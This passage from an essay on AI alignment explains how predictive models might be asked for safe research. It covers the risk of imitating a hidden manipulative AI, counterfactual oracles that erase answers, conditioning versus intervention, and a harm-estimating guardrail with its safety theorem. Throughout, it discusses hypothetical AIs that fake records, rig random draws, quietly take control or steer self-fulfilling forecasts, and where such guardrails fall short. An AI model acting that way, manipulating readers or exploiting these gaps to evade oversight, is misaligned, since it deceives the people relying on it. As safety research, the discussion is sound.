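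The harm comes from conditioning on a poor substitute for the objective, such as a score above some threshold. Russo gives an example with 100 options, of which 99 have erratic rewards averaging 0.5 and one reliably yields about 0.9. Conditioning on a moderately high score favours the reliable option and works better than conditioning on the faithful measure of success. If the threshold is too high, the agent starts to prefer the erratic options, which occasionally yield more, and performs worse than it did at the start. A historical record with no AI catastrophe is also a substitute for what the user wants, and a concealed AI would produce such a record as reliably as a safe one.

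## Ways to ask a predictor without the misleading inference

A user can condition the predictor on a different record, one for which a concealed AI is a less likely explanation. Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking for the work of people in a world without powerful AI, and consider several conditions that might pick out such a world.

### Conditions that rule out AI

The simplest approach is to predict only the near future, which leaves little time for anyone to build a dangerous AI. But a surprisingly good result within a few weeks would itself be evidence of an AI author. The user could instead condition on an event that would delay AI for a long time, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories, or a nuclear war that enough alignment researchers survive to continue their work. These events don't have to be desirable, only reasonably likely according to the model. The user would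 then be conditioning on the war that Garrabrant wanted forecasters to set aside, because it prevents AGI.

The drawback is that no later event can rule out an AI that already exists and fakes the evidence. Suppose the model gives a 20% chance that someone builds a manipulative AI during the period it is predicting, and a 0.1% chance that one already exists. A nuclear war next month has a 2% chance and would prevent anyone from building an AI later, so the user conditions on news of such a war. If an existing AI would certainly fake this news, the probability that one exists rises from 0.1% to 4.8%, still far below 20%. But if the model had started with a 1% chance of an existing AI, that probability would rise to 34%, and the user would have done better not conditioning on the news.

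These probabilities are the model's and may differ from its users'. A model that is very good at predicting international politics might assign nuclear war a much lower probability than they do, so the condition could be dangerous without their knowing it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest first getting the model's probability for the event, although this is harder for imaginary versions of the present than for future events.

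Developers could also train the model only on older text and have it predict events up to the present, because a hidden AI is less likely to have existed in the past. This gives up a lot of training data. If they instead train on everything and ask about an imaginary past, the training data can contradict the question. For example, data up to 2022 shows that there was no nuclear war in 2020, so a model trained on it may make predictions as if a report of one were fiction or an AI had tampered with the record.

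Another option is to accept that the predicted world contains AIs and condition on their being safe, for example by specifying that all the leading developers adopt a particular method. The user then needs to know fairly well which methods are safe. If the model gives a method no chance of working, conditioning on an announcement of its success will only raise the model's probability of a mistake or manipulation.

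Users could also divide a project into parts and request many short predictions. They couldn't feed one prediction into the next, because a year of research that appears overnight is even stranger than a year of research that appears in a year. Each request also adds risk. If the model has an independent 1% chance of predicting a manipulative AI on each request, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 requests. The risk doesn't grow this way if the model's predictions already reflect whether such AIs are likely and only its users are unsure.

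The model must also interpret the condition as referring to the intended time. Hubinger and colleagues asked a GPT-3.5 model whether newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same text with an earlier date. A request for a paper from 2040 might therefore produce a present-day writer's idea of such a paper. Developers could label each training text with its date and web address, so that users could condition on a post appearing on a particular site in 2040. The model would still observe only the label, not the actual date or source, so it would need good evidence that labels in its training data are genuine.

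Hubinger and colleagues have no preference between asking a predictor about the future and asking it about an altered present. Human research will be more advanced in the future, but there will also be more powerful AIs. The present has fewer such AIs, but outstanding research is less likely there. In either case, they advise trying progressively less likely conditions until the answers stop improving. This can't yield work beyond what a human society could produce, because only an AI could have produced it.

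### Erasing answers at random

A predictor can also affect the world through its own answers. If people trust its forecast that a share price will fall, they sell, and the price falls. Several different forecasts may be self-fulfilling in this way, and a system rewarded for accuracy has a reason to choose whichever makes events easiest to predict.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle" to remove this incentive. (An oracle is an AI restricted to answering questions.) After the oracle answers, a random event occasionally erases the answer before anyone reads it. An automated system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The rest of the time, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. Its expected reward is therefore

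P(erasure) × (expected score, given erasure).

If the score is minus the squared error, the oracle's best answer is the average outcome in cases where nobody reads the forecast. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it gets no reward when anyone reads the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would make 6 with no forecast published, the counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6, but publishing that answer raises the profit to 7.8. The self-fulfilling forecast is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero for forecasts that were erased before anyone saw them, but not for published ones. The oracle avoids self-fulfilling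 answers by predicting profits in a slightly different world, where nobody sees the forecast.

Conditioning on erasure is harmless because the event is random. Let C be any earlier state of the world, such as the economy or the presence of a hidden AI. Erasure is equally likely whatever C is, so

P(C | erasure) = P(C) × P(erasure | C) / P(erasure) = P(C).

Conditioning on erasure changes the model's beliefs about the effects of erasure but not its beliefs about the past. Intervening to cause erasure does the same, so both give the same prediction. Conditioning on people choosing to ignore a powerful predictor would be different. People are unlikely to do that, so Hubinger and colleagues worry that the model would infer that a deceptive AI had already taken over.

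The method doesn't require a system that seeks rewards. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) describes a version that predicts the next observation assuming it has received an erasure signal. Comparing its predictions with and without the signal shows how much influence an answer could have. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) introduces a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the AI uses for planning.

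In the original design, someone must be able to check the answer after an erasure. The oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if people test the treatment when they haven't read its answer. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first could then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

Rubi and Johannes, two of Hubinger's co-authors, point out in an Alignment Forum post that this could happen without anyone intending it. If two companies each have a counterfactual oracle, each oracle predicts a world in which its own answer is hidden but the other's is public. In the company example, each oracle's answer would be 4.2 plus 60% of the other's. Both answers must then be 10.5, which is the self-fulfilling forecast again. Avoiding this requires predictions about a world where nobody can build an oracle,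 and Rubi and Johannes say that nobody knows how to train for that.

The design also doesn't help if the predicted world already contains a dangerous AI. Conditioning on a truly random erasure doesn't change the probability of such an AI, so the oracle may still predict what that AI would write. Conditioning could make matters worse if the model assigns some probability to an AI having rigged the draw. Suppose erasure has a one in 1,000 chance, and the model assigns a 1% probability to a hidden AI that would always cause it. Conditioning on erasure raises the probability of the hidden AI to 91%. If answers were erased one time in ten, the probability would rise to only 9%, but users would lose a tenth of the answers.

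### Intervening instead of conditioning

A predictor can also draw false conclusions from its own actions. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this with a game in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, but the model can't see where the prize is.

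When the model watches the expert open box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there. But if the model plays the game itself, picks box 1 at random, and conditions on this choice as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain that it will find the prize, an error that Ortega and colleagues call a delusion. It would be equally certain after picking box 2.

The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention:

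P(prize | do(open box 1)) = P(prize is in box 1) = 1/2.

The delusion can persist even when the model sees the results of its actions. In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model imitates the expert, picks machine 3 and wins nothing. Its probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If it also counts its own choice as evidence, the probability rises to 33%. In one simulated run, a model that made this mistake chose machine 3 on 19 of its 20 turns and won only five times.

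Language models can make the same mistake in conversation. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it, but when asked again, it repeats the claim because it treated its own words as evidence. A model that writes out a predicted research paper, however, should treat its earlier sentences as evidence, because it is sampling what a single author would write. Treating them as interventions would remove the paper's consistency without making a hidden AI author any less likely.

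Conditioning and intervening agree when the model's inputs include everything that influences both the action and its outcome. If the boxes were transparent, the choice of box would reveal nothing new about where the prize was. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, notes that in such cases an ordinary model can learn the effects of actions from records, given enough data on the relevant situations. When important causes are hidden, someone has to supply the causal structure. For example, if opening a box made the prize appear inside it, predicting the prize every time would be correct.

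Ortega and colleagues argue that conditioning on a desired goal is a delusion too. Choosing a goal is an action, so it shouldn't count as evidence about the hidden state of the world. The agents that gamble because they assume a high score make this mistake. Their argument suggests that a user who wants a good outcome should intervene to produce one, but "no catastrophe" doesn't specify an intervention.

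In a causal diagram, intervening on a variable removes the arrows that lead into it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) gives the example of switching on a sprinkler, which removes the arrow from season to sprinkler. There is no comparable switch for the absence of catastrophe, because whether a catastrophe happens depends on wars, AI developers, governments and much else.

The probabilities of the remaining futures depend heavily on which intervention prevents the catastrophes. In the earlier example of four futures, 55% of worlds had a visible AI catastrophe. If a breakthrough in alignment had prevented all of these catastrophes, the probability of safe AI would be 85%. If a worldwide ban had prevented them, safe AI would stay at 30%, and worlds without advanced AI would rise to 65%. If the AIs had instead taken control quietly, concealed control would rise to 60%.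 None of the three versions has a visible catastrophe, but no one can say what research these worlds would produce without knowing which version the user means.

There is also a practical obstacle, because a language model receives the same text whether the user wants it to condition or intervene. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an event and its intervened version as different symbols, and training the model on each separately. For actions, the model chooses first and an expert then reveals what they would have done. Recordings of experts aren't enough on their own because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model chose differently.

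### Asking for the probability of harm

A user can ask how likely a bad outcome is instead of assuming a good one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Scientist AI for this purpose. Its predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true given some context, rather than writing what a person would probably write next.

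The training data separate claims from facts. If the Flat Earth Society states that the Earth is accelerating upward, the data record only that the society said so. The predictor has to estimate the probability of a separate statement, that the Earth is in fact accelerating upward. Similarly, a newspaper report that AI is under control would count as a claim. If this worked, users could condition on there being no hidden AI, not just on a record that shows none. But that wouldn't solve Garrabrant's problem, because Alice's forecast would shift towards earlier AGI even if the condition referred to the actual absence of war.

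The proposed guardrail avoids the problem by not assuming that harm is absent. Let H be a harmful event chosen by the designers, c the context and q the answer. The guardrail calculates

log-odds of H given c and do(release q) − log-odds of H given c and do(withhold the answer).

The system withholds the answer if the difference between the two log-odds reaches a set threshold, where the log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Both log-odds are calculated under interventions, so the decision to release an answer doesn't count as evidence about the past, and a hidden AI is equally likely in both cases.

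Because the guardrail measures added harm in log-odds, it is more permissive when the world is already dangerous. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% increases the log-odds by 0.69, while one that raises it from 10% to 10.1% increases them by only 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold the first answer and release the second, though each adds one chance in a thousand of harm. The guardrail also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option.

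Bengio and colleagues deal with self-fulfilling forecasts by looking for an answer that is still correct after it is released. In the company example, that answer would be 10.5, whereas the counterfactual oracle would answer 6. If several answers qualify, separate code chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm.

#### How training is supposed to keep the predictor neutral

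The guardrail depends on accurate estimates from the predictor, so Bengio and colleagues require "consequence-invariant" training, which is meant to give the predictor no incentive to distort them. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers may not reward it or choose between versions of it based on the effects its answers would have. It can still learn to predict those effects. Developers can add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as further observations.

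The formal definition involves swapping future outcomes that were equally likely at the start. It requires training to treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In one example, forecasts influence whether a point moves left or right along a line. A predictor that satisfies the definition can't steer the point towards a place on the right from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards the mirror-image place on the left. However, it could steer the point towards the centre, which is its own mirror image, so the definition rules out only some hidden goals.

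The main safety theorem concerns predictors that would cause too much harm even with the guardrail in place:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

To define R, Bengio and colleagues group untrained predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. But if C were a billion, the theorem would guarantee nothing. In practice, no one can calculate either number directly. The proof assumes that C exists, and the rest is a few lines of algebra.

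The argument that R is small assumes that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make them all. They stress that the figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But if the errors aren't independent, a single mistaken belief, such as that gradual influence is harmless, could produce all 10,000 at once, and the share of dangerous predictors might be closer to 1%.

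The theorem also measures danger by the ideal predictor's beliefs, which may be wrong if the data are poor. If the data make a hidden AI seem too unlikely, the theorem offers no protection. Limiting the effect of each answer also doesn't guarantee a limit on the total effect. If 1,000 answers each increased the log-odds of harm by 0.009 and the increases added up, a one-in-a-million risk would become about 0.8%. Bengio and colleagues treat the safety of the whole sequence of answers as an additional assumption.

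Bengio and colleagues' paper sets out requirements for separating claims from facts, but not a finished algorithm. Its safety argument does not cover uncoordinated honest errors or deliberate misuse. It also leaves interactions between several predictors, which cause problems for counterfactual oracles, to later work. The paper suggests searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores. This search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare if it found many, but it couldn't prove the claim by finding none.

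Madapathi tested a much simpler scheme related to the guardrail, in which a planner simulates the effects of each possible action and rejects those that look unsafe. The tests used artificial worlds with 10 or 20 variables. The scores measure how often the planner acted unsafely, where 0 is the rate for a planner that knows the world's true rules and 1 is the rate for one that expects its actions to change nothing. In the smaller worlds, the best conventional model scored 0.31. A model with an explicit causal structure did better, but still scored 0.25 despite having correctly identified every causal link. In the larger worlds, the two models scored 0.53 and 0.41.

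The causal model had an important advantage in these tests because it started with the variables that mattered. When it had to find its own variables, its score in the smaller worlds worsened to 0.68, which was worse than the scores of all the conventional models. Scientist AI would face a harder version of this problem because its variables are statements in ordinary language, and it would have to learn what they mean.
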